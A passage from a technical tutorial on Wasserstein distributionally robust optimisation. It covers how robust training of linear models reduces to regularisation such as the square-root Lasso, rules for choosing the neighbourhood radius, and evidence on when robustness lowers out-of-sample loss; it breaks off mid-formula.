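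With more features, the problem remains a linear programme if the loss is piecewise linear, the possible data values are defined by linear inequalities, and the ground cost uses the ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. Only the shared budget connects the calculations for different data points, so several computers can divide the work on a large data set.

### When the loss is not of this kind

Squared loss is convex in the inputs and is not the largest of finitely many concave functions, so these results do not cover it. For linear models the problem is still easy, because the most damaging way to move an input is along one fixed direction if the model's prediction is too high and in the opposite direction if it is too low, which leaves only the distance t to find. At order 2 there is an exact formula. At higher finite orders, Stefansson and colleagues show that the payoff has a single peak as t varies, which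 a computer can find quickly. For general quadratic losses at order 2 with the straight-line distance, the tutorial gives a semidefinite programme, a type of convex problem whose unknowns form matrices.

Other convex losses can be much harder. One example in the tutorial is a linear function of the data plus the Euclidean length of a transformed data vector. At order 1 with the ℓ∞ norm, computing the robust loss exactly is NP-hard for this function, so no fast general algorithm is known.

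The modeller can then approximate the loss by the largest of several concave functions. On a closed and bounded set, this approximation can come as close as desired to any continuous loss, though it may take many functions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also show that their convex problem still gives an upper bound on the robust loss when the functions that make up the loss are not concave. A model trained on that bound is still protected but may be more conservative than necessary, and for some losses the bound is infinite.

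Two simpler bounds hold at every order. The robust loss is at most the average loss on the data plus δ times the steepest slope of the loss. It is at least the highest average loss that the adversary can reach by moving data points without splitting them. These bounds can be far apart. For example, take a single data point at 0, order 2, δ = 0.5, and a loss that is zero up to 1 and rises with slope 1 after that. The upper bound is 0.5 and the lower bound is 0, while the robust loss is 0.0625. Gao and Kleywegt show how to close the gap between the lower bound and the robust loss by replacing each data point with several copies that can move separately. Here, 16 copies are enough, because moving one of them to 2 gives exactly 0.0625.

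The most serious problem occurs when the payoff has many peaks and the search cannot confirm that it has found the highest. Stopping at a lower peak underestimates the highest payoff, so the calculated value may be below the true robust loss and no longer guarantees protection over the neighbourhood. Neural networks usually have this problem, and their developers rely on gradient-based approximations.

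## When guarding against the worst case is the same as regularisation

For a linear model, the worst-case loss often simplifies to the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on the size of the slopes, which makes robust training a form of regularisation. This link is older than Wasserstein neighbourhoods. In *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019) trace it to El Ghaoui and Lebret, who showed in 1997 that protecting least-squares regression against bounded errors in the data leads to a penalty of this kind.

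### Squared loss at order 2

Suppose a linear model predicts θ·x, the sum of each feature times its slope, and the adversary may change the inputs but not the outcomes. Moving an input by a distance t changes the prediction by at most t‖θ‖\*. Here ‖θ‖\* is the dual norm of the slopes, the largest change in the prediction that a move of length 1 can cause, so it depends on how the ground cost measures length. For slopes of 3 and −4, the dual norm is 5 if length is measured by the straight-line ℓ2 norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm it is 7, because the adversary can change both features by 1 at once. Under the ℓ1 norm it is 4, because the adversary does best by changing only the second feature.

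Let rᵢ be the model's error at the i-th data point. The adversary pushes the prediction further from the outcome, so a move of length tᵢ raises the squared error from rᵢ² to (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖θ‖\*)². At order 2, the average of the tᵢ² may not exceed δ². Splitting a point between two destinations gains nothing, because the raised error is a concave function of the budget tᵢ² spent on the point. The average of the raised errors is

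(1/N) Σ rᵢ² + 2‖θ‖\* (1/N) Σ |rᵢ|tᵢ + ‖θ‖\*² (1/N) Σ tᵢ².

Write R for the root mean squared error on the data, so that the first term is R². The last term is at most δ²‖θ‖\*². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the middle term is at most 2δR‖θ‖\*, and it reaches this value when each tᵢ is proportional to |rᵢ| and the adversary spends its whole budget. The three terms then add up to a perfect square:

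robust loss of θ = (R + δ‖θ‖\*)².

The adversary moves a point further the worse the model already predicts it.

The model that minimises this square also minimises R + δ‖θ‖\*. With the ℓ∞ ground cost, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute slopes, so minimising R + δ‖θ‖\* gives the square-root Lasso, a regression method that Belloni, Chernozhukov and Wang proposed in 2011. Its penalty sets many slopes to exactly zero, which helps when only a few features matter. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, proved that the square-root Lasso is the same as robust training at order 2.

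The better-known Lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, minimises R² + λ Σ|θⱼ|. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the two methods give the same model when λ = 2δR, with R taken from the fitted model. A good λ therefore depends on how noisy the outcomes are, but a good δ need not.

### The two-point example solved

For the data points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and the predictor y = θx, the mean squared error is 1 + (1 − θ)², so ordinary training gives a slope of 1. Robust training at order 2 with radius δ minimises √(1 + (1 − θ)²) + δ|θ|. The solution is θ = 1 − δ/√(1 − δ²) until the slope reaches zero at δ = 1/√2, about 0.71, and the slope stays at zero for every larger radius.

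| Radius δ | Slope from robust training | Its ordinary loss | Its robust loss | Robust loss of slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.07 | 1.48 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.87 | 2.25 |
| 0.71 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.91 |

At a radius of 0.5, robust training lowers the slope from 1 to about 0.42. The robust loss falls from 2.25 to 1.87, and the ordinary loss rises from 1 to 1.33. If the two points represent their source accurately, guarding against other distributions adds 0.33 to the loss without any benefit.

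The worst case changes with the new slope. The model now misses the outcome by 1.58 at the first point and by only 0.42 at the second, so the adversary lowers the first input by 0.68 and the second by 0.18. Fitting ordinary least squares to the moved points, (0.32, 2) and (−1.18, 0), gives a slope of 0.42 again. Blanchet and colleagues show that the robust model is always, as here, the best ordinary model for some distribution in the neighbourhood.

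### Losses with a limited slope

Order 1 is enough for losses whose steepness has a limit, such as absolute error, the hinge loss and the logistic loss. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that, for a linear model with fixed outcomes and a convex loss whose steepest slope is L, the robust loss at order 1 is

average loss on the data + δL‖θ‖\*.

This is the upper bound from the previous section, since the loss rises by at most L‖θ‖\* per unit that an input moves. At order 1, the adversary can get arbitrarily close to this bound by moving a tiny share of one data point's probability very far, to where the loss is close to its steepest. L is 1 for absolute error, logistic regression and support vector machines. For the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, L is the error size at which it switches between the two.

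At order 1 the penalty does not depend on how well the model fits, so a small change in the radius can change the fitted model abruptly. In the two-point example with absolute error, every slope from 0 to 2 has an average loss of 1, so any positive radius makes the fitted slope zero.

The formula also assumes that the data can take any value. If the modeller rules out impossible values, the formula becomes an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss. A modeller who uses the penalty instead of solving the full problem may then be more conservative than necessary.

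Standard penalties correspond to an infinite transport cost for changing outcomes. Every distribution in the neighbourhood then contains only outcomes that are already in the training data, which Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues call counterintuitive. If changing the outcome has the same transport cost as an equal change in an input, the penalty applies to the longer vector (θ, −1) instead of θ. With the ℓ1 dual norm, this only adds a constant to the penalty, so the fitted model stays the same. With the ℓ2 norm, the penalty becomes δL√(‖θ‖² + 1), which is almost flat near θ = 0 and so shrinks small slopes less than the standard penalty does.

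In classification, a finite cost κ for flipping a label has a different effect. Flipping the label of a correctly classified point raises the logistic loss by exactly the score the model gave to the right label. Their formula implies that the adversary prefers this to moving inputs only if the point lies further than κ from the decision boundary. The robust loss is therefore the same as with fixed labels unless some points lie that far out, in which case it adds a penalty for being very confident about them.

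The usual support vector machine penalises the squared length of the slopes, and Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues note that their robust problem does not produce that term. The robust problem still leads to the same models, because for every radius some strength of the squared penalty gives the same solution.

Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, determine when worst-case training of a linear model exactly matches regularisation. The loss must grow like the error raised to the order of the neighbourhood. At order 3 with cubed absolute errors, for example, the robust loss is the cube of (the cube root of the average loss + δ‖θ‖\*). The paper identifies the losses for which such a relation holds and proves that there are no others. It also extends the result to some criteria that are not averages, such as the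 CVaR that one version of the support vector machine minimises.

### Squared loss at higher orders

Squared loss at an order above 2 has no such formula. Stefansson and colleagues study it for all orders from 2 to infinity, again with fixed outcomes. They prove that the robust loss is the highest value of

(1/N) Σ (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖θ‖\*)²

over all allowances tᵢ whose average p-th power is at most δ^p. Their proof uses the same concavity as the derivation above, which holds at every order from 2 upwards. At order 2 the expression becomes the square-root Lasso. At infinite order every allowance is δ, which gives adversarial training. In the two-point example with δ = 0.5, adversarial training gives a slope of 0.40 instead of 0.42, and the slope does not reach zero until δ = 1.

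The orders in between require an algorithm. Stefansson and colleagues offer two, which gave nearly identical results in their tests. The one that was faster on large samples alternates between updating the allowances and fitting a weighted regression with a squared penalty.

The error guarantees assume that outcomes follow a true linear model plus noise. They bound the average squared gap between the fitted and true predictions at the training inputs. If the features are bounded and the noise is normal, a suitable radius makes this gap shrink at least as fast as 1/√N. The rate improves to 1/N under the ℓ∞ ground cost if the true model uses only some of the features and no small group of features comes too close to duplicating others. Researchers had already proved both rates for the square-root Lasso and for adversarial training.

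In simulations at orders 2, 3, 6 and infinity, the gap shrank at about the predicted rates, and the order made little difference. Neither the theory nor the simulations cover new inputs or a change in the source of the data, so they are not direct evidence about out-of-sample error.

**A radius that does not depend on the noise.** The guarantees require δ to exceed a certain ratio. Its numerator measures how strongly the noise happens to line up with the features, and its denominator measures the size of the noise. Doubling the noise doubles both, so the ratio stays the same. The modeller can therefore set

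δ = K·M·√(log(d/γ)/N)

without estimating the noise level. Here d is the number of features, M is a bound on their absolute values, and the guarantee of the slower rate fails with a probability below 4γ. The constant K has to exceed about 3.5 for the ℓ∞ ground cost.

That constant is large in practice. One of their simulations has ten features between −1 and 1. Five have a true slope of 3, and the other five have a slope of 0. With 500 data points and γ = 0.01, the formula gives a radius of about 0.42. But at order 2 all the slopes reach zero at a radius of about 0.3, so at the formula's radius the model would predict zero for everything. The formula is more useful for judging how the radius should change with the sample size than for setting its actual value.

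When there are more features than data points, many linear models fit the data exactly, including the noise. Stefansson and colleagues show that if the radius is below a certain threshold, robust training yields the one with the smallest dual norm. A small positive radius therefore does not stop a model from reproducing the noise in its sample. The threshold is the same for all orders above 2 and typically higher at order 2, so the square-root Lasso typically still fits the data exactly at some radii where adversarial training no longer does.

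At the other extreme, the model predicts zero for everything once δ reaches ‖Σ xᵢyᵢ‖ / (N^(1/p)‖y‖_q), where y is the list of outcomes and 1/p + 1/q = 1. At order 2 with the ℓ∞ ground cost, if the modeller has centred the data and scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, this threshold is the largest absolute correlation between any feature and the outcome. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so under those conditions there is no reason to try a radius above 1.

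The two thresholds can coincide, as they do for a single data point whose input has length 3. Robust training then fits the point exactly at every radius below 3 and predicts zero at every radius above 3. At a radius of 3, the adversary can move the input to zero, where the slopes have no effect.

### Quantile regression

Quantile regression estimates the value that the outcome will stay below with probability α, such as the stock that will meet demand on 90% of days. Its loss, the check loss, adds α for each unit by which the forecast is too low and 1 − α for each unit by which it is too high. It grows in proportion to the error, so at orders above 1 it falls outside the class that Wu and colleagues identified.

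Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, show that a penalty nonetheless appears once the modeller also optimises the intercept, the constant that the model adds to every forecast. The adversary may change outcomes as well as inputs, and the lowest attainable robust loss equals the minimum of

average check loss + c·δ‖(θ, −1)‖\*.

For α = 0.9, c is 0.9 at order 1, 0.3 at order 2 and 0.18 at infinite order. Minimising this expression gives the right slopes at every order, but at orders above 1 it gives the wrong intercept, because the robust model's intercept is higher when α is above one half and lower when α is below it. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, at orders above 1, the check loss is the only convex loss, up to shifting and rescaling, for which guarding against the worst case amounts to adding a penalty in this way.

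The newsvendor's problem shows where the shift comes from. It has no inputs, and the best order quantity is the α-quantile of demand. For α = 0.9, a distance of order 2 and a radius of 3 copies, the adversary raises the top tenth of demand by 9 copies and lowers the rest by 1. The best quantity then rises by 4 copies, midway between the two moves. In general, it rises by (δ/2)(2α − 1)/√(α(1 − α)), which is Scarf's 1958 correction with the radius δ in place of the standard deviation. Ordinary regularisation leaves the quantity unchanged because there are no slopes to shrink, and robust training with a distance of order 1 also leaves it unchanged, whatever the radius.

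The two models therefore have the same value on the training data but can differ on new data. Let s be the upward shift in the intercept, for α above one half, and let F(u) be the probability that a new outcome exceeds the regularised forecast by no more than u. Zhang and colleagues show that the regularised model's expected loss minus the robust model's is

∫₀ˢ [α − F(u)] du.

If forecasts meant to cover 90% of new outcomes cover only 85%, raising them reduces the loss until coverage reaches 90%, and raising them further increases it. The robust model is certain to do better if its upward shift stops before coverage reaches 90%. Small samples with many features tend to produce forecasts that cover too few outcomes, which favours the robust model, at least when the radius is small.

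Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 30 features, α = 0.9 and order 2. With 50 or 100 data points, the robust model had a lower test loss than the regularised one, both at the best radius and generally across radii. The gap was narrower with 200. The robust model's average intercept was closer to the 90% quantile of the noise (6.41) with 50 data points, at 7.21 against 4.44 for the regularised model, but further from it with 200, at 7.73 against 6.12. An intercept above the quantile can still help, because errors in the slopes spread new outcomes more widely around the forecasts than the noise alone would. A modeller could get the same benefit by tuning the intercept of a regularised model separately. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and they present having a single setting for the slopes and intercept as an advantage of their method.

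### Does the method only rename known penalties?

Where robust training of a linear model is exactly equivalent to adding a penalty that statisticians already use, the adversary brings no gain in accuracy and may seem unnecessary. Chen and Paschalidis (2018), in *A Robust Learning Approach for Regression Models Based on Distributionally Robust Optimization*, concede that their formulation "simply reduces to regularized regression models". In the two-point example, a radius of 0.5, a Lasso penalty of 1.15 and a squared penalty of 1.37 all give a slope of 0.42. Tuning the radius on validation data searches the same set of models as tuning the Lasso penalty, so no test on new data can favour one set over the other.

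Defenders reply that the adversary explains the penalty. The ground cost determines the penalty's form: if changing a feature has a low ground cost, its slope gets a large penalty. Chen and Paschalidis use this to justify weighting features differently. It also gives a reason to choose one standard penalty over another. For example, a modeller who expects small errors in all the features at once should penalise the sum of the absolute slopes.

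This explanation is helpful, but it is not the only one. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues mention that statisticians also derive the ℓ1 and squared ℓ2 penalties from prior beliefs about the slopes. Adversarial training offers another robust explanation, since with a radius of 0.48 it also gives a slope of 0.42 in the two-point example. At order 1, the explanation also relies on an adversary that sends a vanishing share of the data towards infinity, which resembles almost no change that a modeller expects.

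The radius also gives the penalty's strength a meaning, because it is a distance in the units of the ground cost. A modeller can compare it with known measurement errors or past changes in the data, or derive it from a statistical rule. Blanchet and colleagues found that setting the penalty with their rule gave predictions about as accurate as choosing it by cross-validation, which repeats validation on several splits of the data. Their rule saves computing time because it avoids refitting the model for many values of the penalty.

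The best answer to the objection is that the method produces models that the standard penalties do not, such as quantile regression with a shifted intercept and classification with a penalty for overconfidence. There is still little evidence that such models predict better. Chen and Paschalidis compared robust absolute-error regression, which penalises (θ, −1), with the usual version, which penalises θ alone. They trained on 100 simulated points, 30% of them outliers, with 20 features each, and tested on clean data. The robust version did better when all the features mattered and the penalty used the ℓ2 norm. When few features mattered and the penalty used the ℓ1 norm, the two did about equally well, as expected, because the penalties then differ only by a constant.

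Chen and Paschalidis later turned to health records in *Distributionally Robust Learning and Applications to Predictive and Prescriptive Health Analytics*. They used robust regression on data from 189,959 patients to find CT scans with unusually high radiation doses. It caught 91% of these scans and correctly cleared 85% of the others, though we can't tell from these rates alone how much the robustness contributed. To predict hospital stays after surgery for about 2.3 million patients, they chose a ground cost that treats related features as a group. The resulting penalty keeps or drops each group as a whole.

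For nonlinear models, robust training usually matches regularisation only approximately. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, show that for a broad class of losses, robust training approaches ordinary training plus a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. At order 2 and a small radius, the penalty is δ times the root mean square of the gradient's size over the data points. It measures how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the data, so it can be small even when the parameters are large. For the two-point data with a slope of 1 and δ = 0.5, the approximation gives a robust loss of 2, while the exact value is 2.25. The missing 0.25 is the δ²‖θ‖\*² term, which becomes negligible as the radius shrinks.

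## How large the neighbourhood should be

Robust training is the same as ordinary training when the radius δ is zero, and it over-fits almost as much when δ is very small. When δ is very large, the data no longer affect the result. Philpott (2022), in *Distributionally robust sample average approximation*, a talk on joint work with Eddie Anderson and Dominic Keehan, gives the example of estimating a quantity that must lie between a and b, with squared loss and a distance of order 1. No two distributions on that range are more than b − a apart, so once δ exceeds b − a, the adversary can pick any of them. The best estimate is then the midpoint (a + b)/2, whatever the data. In linear regression, a large enough δ makes all the slopes zero.

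Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing an intermediate radius. Some are designed to make the robust loss a reliable upper bound on the loss on new data. Others are for minimising the loss on new data, which can require a smaller radius. A modeller who expects the source of the data to change may need a larger radius.

### Making the ball contain the true distribution

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn choose δ so that the order-1 ball contains the true distribution P with probability at least 1 − β, for example 95%. When it does, the robust loss of every model, including the one that training selects, is at least its expected loss on new data.

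Their formula for δ comes from a theorem of Fournier and Guillin. For N independent data points in m dimensions (m = 2 needs a slightly different formula), the probability that P is at least δ away from the data is at most

c₁ exp(−c₂ N δ^max(m,2))

for any δ up to 1. Setting this equal to β and solving for δ gives

δ = ( log(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(m,2)).

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on how thin the tails of P are. The theorem requires light tails, meaning that the average of exp(‖z‖^a) must be finite for some a above 1. This excludes the Pareto distributions discussed earlier.

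In m > 2 dimensions, δ shrinks like N^(−1/m). Halving δ takes 2^m times as much data, which is 8 times in three dimensions and 1,024 times in ten. This is an example of the curse of dimensionality.

A better proof would not remove the curse of dimensionality, because the empirical distribution occupies only N points, and turning P into it means moving every bit of probability at least as far as the nearest data point. Suppose ten features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the ground cost counts only the largest change in any feature. The region within a distance r of some data point has a volume of at most N(2r)¹⁰. The average distance to the nearest data point is therefore at least 0.228 with 1,000 data points, wherever they lie, and at least 0.114 with a million. The ball's radius must be at least this large for the ball to contain P.

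Such a radius can make a regression useless. Each of these features has a standard deviation of 0.289, so 0.228 is about 0.79 standard deviations. At order 2, with standardised features, every slope is zero once δ exceeds the largest correlation between a feature and the outcome. With 1,000 data points, training over a ball that contains P would therefore set all ten slopes to zero, unless one of the features has a correlation of more than about 0.79 with the outcome.

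Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call this radius over-conservative in practice and recommend tuning it on the data instead. The formula's constants are loose, so the ball excludes P far less often than the formula allows for, and the bound may hold even when P lies outside the ball. The formula also doesn't use the observed data.

### Bounding the loss with a smaller ball

For the robust loss to be an upper bound on the expected loss under P, the ball only needs to contain some distribution with an expected loss at least that high. It does not need to contain P itself.

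A short calculation shows how much this helps for a single model fixed in advance. Suppose the ten features are still uniform, the loss is convex with a steepest slope of L, and the adversary may use values outside the 0-to-1 range. The robust loss at order 1 is then the average loss plus δL. Within the range, the loss varies by at most L. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, the average loss on the sample therefore falls short of the expected loss by δL or more with a probability of at most exp(−2Nδ²), regardless of the number of features. To reduce this bound to 5% with 1,000 data points, δ has to be 0.039, about a sixth of the value needed for the neighbourhood to contain P. With a million data points, δ has to be 0.0012, about a ninetieth of the value needed to contain P.

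Training chooses the model after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for the whole family of models at once. Rui Gao showed in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) that a radius δ proportional to 1/√N is still enough, apart from a small remainder. Halving δ then takes four times the data in any dimension. The result assumes a condition on P that rules out heavy tails and a family of models that is not too rich.

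Lam (2021) notes in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* that similar results exist for neighbourhoods that only reweight the data. Such a neighbourhood never contains a continuous P, but the robust loss can still be an upper bound on the expected loss under P with high confidence.

Montiel Olea, Rush and colleagues (2022), in *The Out-of-Sample Prediction Error of the √LASSO and Related Estimators*, change the distance instead. A linear model with slopes γ reduces each data point to one number, its error y − γ·x. To compare two distributions, they take the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of this error under each, and divide it by 1 + ρ(γ), where ρ is the regularisation penalty. Their max-sliced distance is the largest such value over all γ. A thousand points cover a line far better than a ten-dimensional space, so the empirical distribution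 approaches P much faster in this distance.

If the loss is the r-th power of the error, the radius needed to contain P shrinks like N^(−1/(2r)), up to a logarithmic factor. For squared error, halving the radius takes about 16 times the data. The number of features affects the constant in the bound but not this rate. The result requires P to have slightly more than 2r finite moments, a much weaker condition than the light tails above, and does not assume that only a few features matter. Robust training over this ball gives the square-root Lasso and its relatives, so a modeller can keep the same algorithm and gain a better guarantee. The recommended δ depends on an unknown moment of the data, but after a suitable rescaling of the features, the modeller only has to estimate a moment of the outcome.

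### The profile method and many features

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy instead choose δ so that the neighbourhood has a high probability, such as 95%, of containing a distribution for which the true best parameters are optimal. For any parameters θ, they consider how far the empirical distribution must move before θ becomes optimal. They set δ to the corresponding quantile of this distance for the true best parameters.

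Estimating a mean with squared loss is the simplest case. The best parameter is the true mean, and the nearest distribution with that mean is the data shifted by the error of the sample mean, so the radius only has to exceed that error. With straight-line distance and ten independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, a radius of about √(18.3/N) is large enough with 95% probability. This is 0.135 for 1,000 data points, and it halves when the number of data points quadruples.

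The method relies on large-sample approximations and does not bound the loss on new data. Its main advantage is the saving in computing time mentioned earlier.

| Rule | δ shrinks like | Data needed to halve δ in ten dimensions | What the rule guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball contains P | N^(−1/10) | 1,024 times | Upper bound on the loss, for every model |
| Gao's bound | N^(−1/2) | 4 times | Upper bound for one family of models, up to a remainder |
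| Max-sliced ball contains P, squared error | N^(−1/4), up to logarithms | About 16 times | Upper bound for linear models |
| Profile method | N^(−1/2) | 4 times | True best parameters are optimal somewhere in the ball |

These rates apply when the sample grows while the number of features stays the same, which doesn't describe a data set with 1,000 points and 1,000 features well. In *The Performance of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust M-Estimators in High Dimensions* (2022), Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler let both numbers grow in proportion. In that limit, they can calculate the squared error of the estimated slopes at any radius by solving an optimisation problem with at most four unknowns, and so compare radii directly. They assume that the features are independent and normally distributed, and they need the distributions of the noise and of the true slopes, which a modeller seldom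 knows.

### How a portfolio changes with δ

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn used a simulated investment problem to test the effect of the radius. The ten assets have normally distributed yearly returns, averaging 3% for the first and 30% for the tenth, and the risk rises with the return. The investor may not bet against an asset, and minimises the average loss plus ten times the CVaR over the worst 20% of outcomes. They trained on 30, 300 or 3,000 observations and repeated each experiment 200 times.

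At order 1, with a ground cost that adds up the changes in all ten returns, their results imply that the robust loss is the ordinary loss on the sample plus 51δ times the largest weight in the portfolio. Putting everything into one asset therefore adds 51δ to the loss, while splitting the money equally adds 5.1δ. As the radius δ grows, reflecting more doubt about the data, the portfolio moves towards equal weights, and beyond a certain radius it stays there.

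As the radius δ increased, the loss on new data first fell, then rose again past a critical value. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn also recorded the reliability of the bound, the share of the 200 runs in which the robust loss was at least as high as the portfolio's true loss. Reliability never fell as the radius increased, and it rose sharply towards 100% near the same critical value. A larger radius therefore improved both the portfolio and the guarantee until the critical value, after which it only made the portfolio worse, since the bound was already almost certain to hold. They saw this pattern consistently in their simulations but could not prove that it always occurs.

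An investor cannot see the true loss, so the radius has to be chosen from the data. A portfolio experiment compared 28 radii between 0 and 0.9, using two methods of choosing among them. The first trained on 80% of the observations and kept the radius that did best on the other 20%. The second was five-fold cross-validation, which used each fifth of the data once for validation, averaged the five best radii, and retrained on all the data. With either method, robust portfolios tended to do better on new data than those from ordinary training or from a rival robust method based on a statistical goodness-of-fit test. Cross-validation did slightly better than the single split and made the bound noticeably more reliable, but it took five times the computing. Cross-validation has no guarantee comparable to the ones above, and it assumes that the validation data resemble the data the model will face.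 Data that arrive over time also have to be split in time order.

A radius chosen for performance can leave the bound unreliable. An investor who wants the bound to hold 90% of the time can instead use the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data with replacement:

1. Draw 50 samples of N observations each. Each one leaves out about a third of the original data, which serve as its validation data.
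2. For each sample and each radius, find the robust portfolio, and compare its robust loss with its average loss on the left-out data.
3. Choose the smallest radius at which the robust loss is higher in at least 90% of the samples, and retrain on all the data.

The bound then held noticeably more often than the 90% and 75% targets required, so the radii were larger than necessary. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suspect that overlap between the samples caused this. They also tried using a similar bootstrap to choose a safety margin, which they added to the loss obtained from ordinary training. The resulting bound held about as often as intended. Someone who only needs a reliable forecast of the loss may therefore not need robust training.

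The radius shrank at about the rate N^(−1/2), however it was chosen. At that rate, increasing the sample from 30 to 3,000 observations cuts the radius by 90%, compared with only 37% at the N^(−1/10) rate. The simulations support using a radius far smaller than the one needed for the neighbourhood to contain P, at least when training and test returns come from the same normal distribution, as they did here.

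### Whether robustness lowers the average error

Lam's theorem appears to contradict the portfolio results. It concerns the excess loss, which is the fitted model's expected loss on new data minus the lowest expected loss that any parameters could achieve. Lam proves that in large samples ordinary training is at least as good as robust training with any radius that shrinks to zero. This holds for the excess loss averaged over training samples, and for the average of any increasing, convex function of it, such as its square. The theorem covers standard regularisation and neighbourhoods that reweight the data, as well as order-1 Wasserstein balls with a convex loss.

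In a model with one parameter, the expected loss is approximately a parabola near the best value, and in suitable units the excess loss is half the squared error of the parameter. Ordinary training has a random error of Y/√N, where Y is a standard normal variable. Robust training with a radius proportional to 1/√N adds a shift of a/√N in a fixed direction, which makes the excess loss (Y + a)²/(2N). Its average is (1 + a²)/(2N) and its variance is (½ + a²)/N². With a = 0.5, the average is 25% higher than under ordinary training and the variance is 50% higher. If the radius shrinks faster than 1/√N, the shift becomes negligible, but if it shrinks more slowly, the shift eventually exceeds the random error and the robust model does much worse.

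Lam reconciles this with the well-known result that a small squared penalty can always lower the average error of a linear regression by pointing out that the gain is of order 1/N², while the excess loss is of order 1/N. For example, when estimating a mean of 1 from data with a standard deviation of 1, the best possible squared penalty lowers the average squared error by 9% with 10 data points, by 1% with 100 and by 0.1% with 1,000. But if the true mean is only 0.1, the best penalty halves the error with 100 data points. Finding the best penalty exactly would require knowing the true mean.

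The theorem assumes a fixed number of parameters, a smooth problem, and new data from the same source as the old. Lam lists small samples, large numbers of features and losses that are not smooth among the cases where other methods can do better. Modellers worry most about over-fitting in these cases, so the theorem does not rule out much of the usual use of robust training. But it removes the reason to use robust training against sampling error when a simple model has plenty of data.

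In *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021) show that, under fairly mild conditions, some departure from ordinary training lowers the average loss on new data. They see no conflict between this result and Lam's theorem for samples of moderate size. However, the departure that helps may be optimistic, meaning that it trains on a favourable distribution instead of a worst-case one. They use reweighted data rather than Wasserstein balls. They show that optimistic solutions are more sensitive than ordinary ones to errors in the assumed distribution, and they warn that with little data it may be hard to find the setting that beats ordinary training.

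### Bias and variation

Philpott shows how to tell in advance whether robustness will help when the loss is a quadratic function of the decision. The average excess loss splits into bias and variation. Bias is the excess loss of the decision averaged over all possible training samples, and variation measures how much the decision changes from sample to sample. Robustness lowers the average loss only if it reduces variation by more than it increases bias.

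Suppose that a producer makes x units at a cost of x²/2 and sells them at an unknown price z, so the loss is x²/2 − zx. The best quantity is the average price. The producer has seen two prices, and the adversary may shift a quarter of the probability from one to the other. It moves that quarter from the higher price to the lower one, so the robust producer makes ¾ of the lower price plus ¼ of the higher. Anderson and Philpott (2021), in *Improving Sample Average Approximation Using Distributional Robustness*, derived a general formula for this problem, and for two prices it gives the following totals:

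| Distribution of prices (average 1) | Training | Average quantity | Bias part | Variation part | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (long upper tail) | Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Exponential (long upper tail) | Robust | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Uniform between 0 and 2 | Ordinary | 1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Uniform between 0 and 2 | Robust | 0.83 | 0.014 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

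The same caution lowers the excess loss by 25% when prices have a long upper tail and raises it by 25% when their distribution is symmetric. With a long upper tail, a sample with an unusually high average probably contains one very high price, so the gap between its prices is also wide. The robust producer cuts output most when the gap is wide. With a symmetric distribution, the gap contains no information about whether the average is too high, and this kind of robustness does harm at every radius.

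A similar condition applies to order-1 Wasserstein balls. In some other problems the radius makes no difference. For example, with squared loss, an order-2 Wasserstein distance and no limits on the data, the robust estimate of a mean is the sample mean for every radius.

Robustness can also help a great deal for reasons that have little to do with caution. If the adversary may reweight about half of the probability, the robust estimate of a mean under squared loss is the midpoint between the lowest and highest observations. Philpott calculates that, for 100 draws from a uniform distribution, the variance of this midpoint is about a sixteenth of the sample mean's. For 100 draws from a normal distribution, it is about nine times the sample mean's. A modeller who does not know the shape of the distribution cannot tell whether the midpoint will have a lower or higher variance than the sample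 mean.

So far, variation has meant differences between training samples. A fitted model's loss also varies from one new case to the next, and robustness has a more dependable effect on this variation. Lam describes work by Gotoh, Kim and Lim on small amounts of robustness against reweighted data. The average loss rises in proportion to δ², while the variance of the loss across cases falls in proportion to δ. When δ is small enough, the variance therefore falls by much more than the average rises.

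Lam doubts that this should count as an improvement. Someone who uses a model on thousands of cases cares about the total, and the variance of the average loss over n cases is only 1/n of the variance for a single case. Someone who dislikes risk can also build that into the loss, as the investor above did with CVaR. The objection is good for a lender with many small loans, but weaker for a one-time decision, like the height of a flood wall, if the loss doesn't already account for risk aversion.

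### A radius for data from a different source

Every rule in the table gives a radius that shrinks to zero as data accumulate. That is right for sampling error, but Li and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that such a neighbourhood offers little protection against a lasting change in the source. If the new data come from a distribution Q at a distance s from P, the neighbourhood must contain Q. By the triangle inequality, adding s to a radius large enough to contain P is sufficient. More data reduce the radius needed to contain P, but not s.

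Montiel Olea and colleagues give a guarantee of this form. With a suitable δ, the following holds with high probability for squared error, every linear model with slopes θ and every distribution Q:

root mean squared error under Q ≤ root mean squared error on the data + (δ + s)(1 + ρ(θ)),

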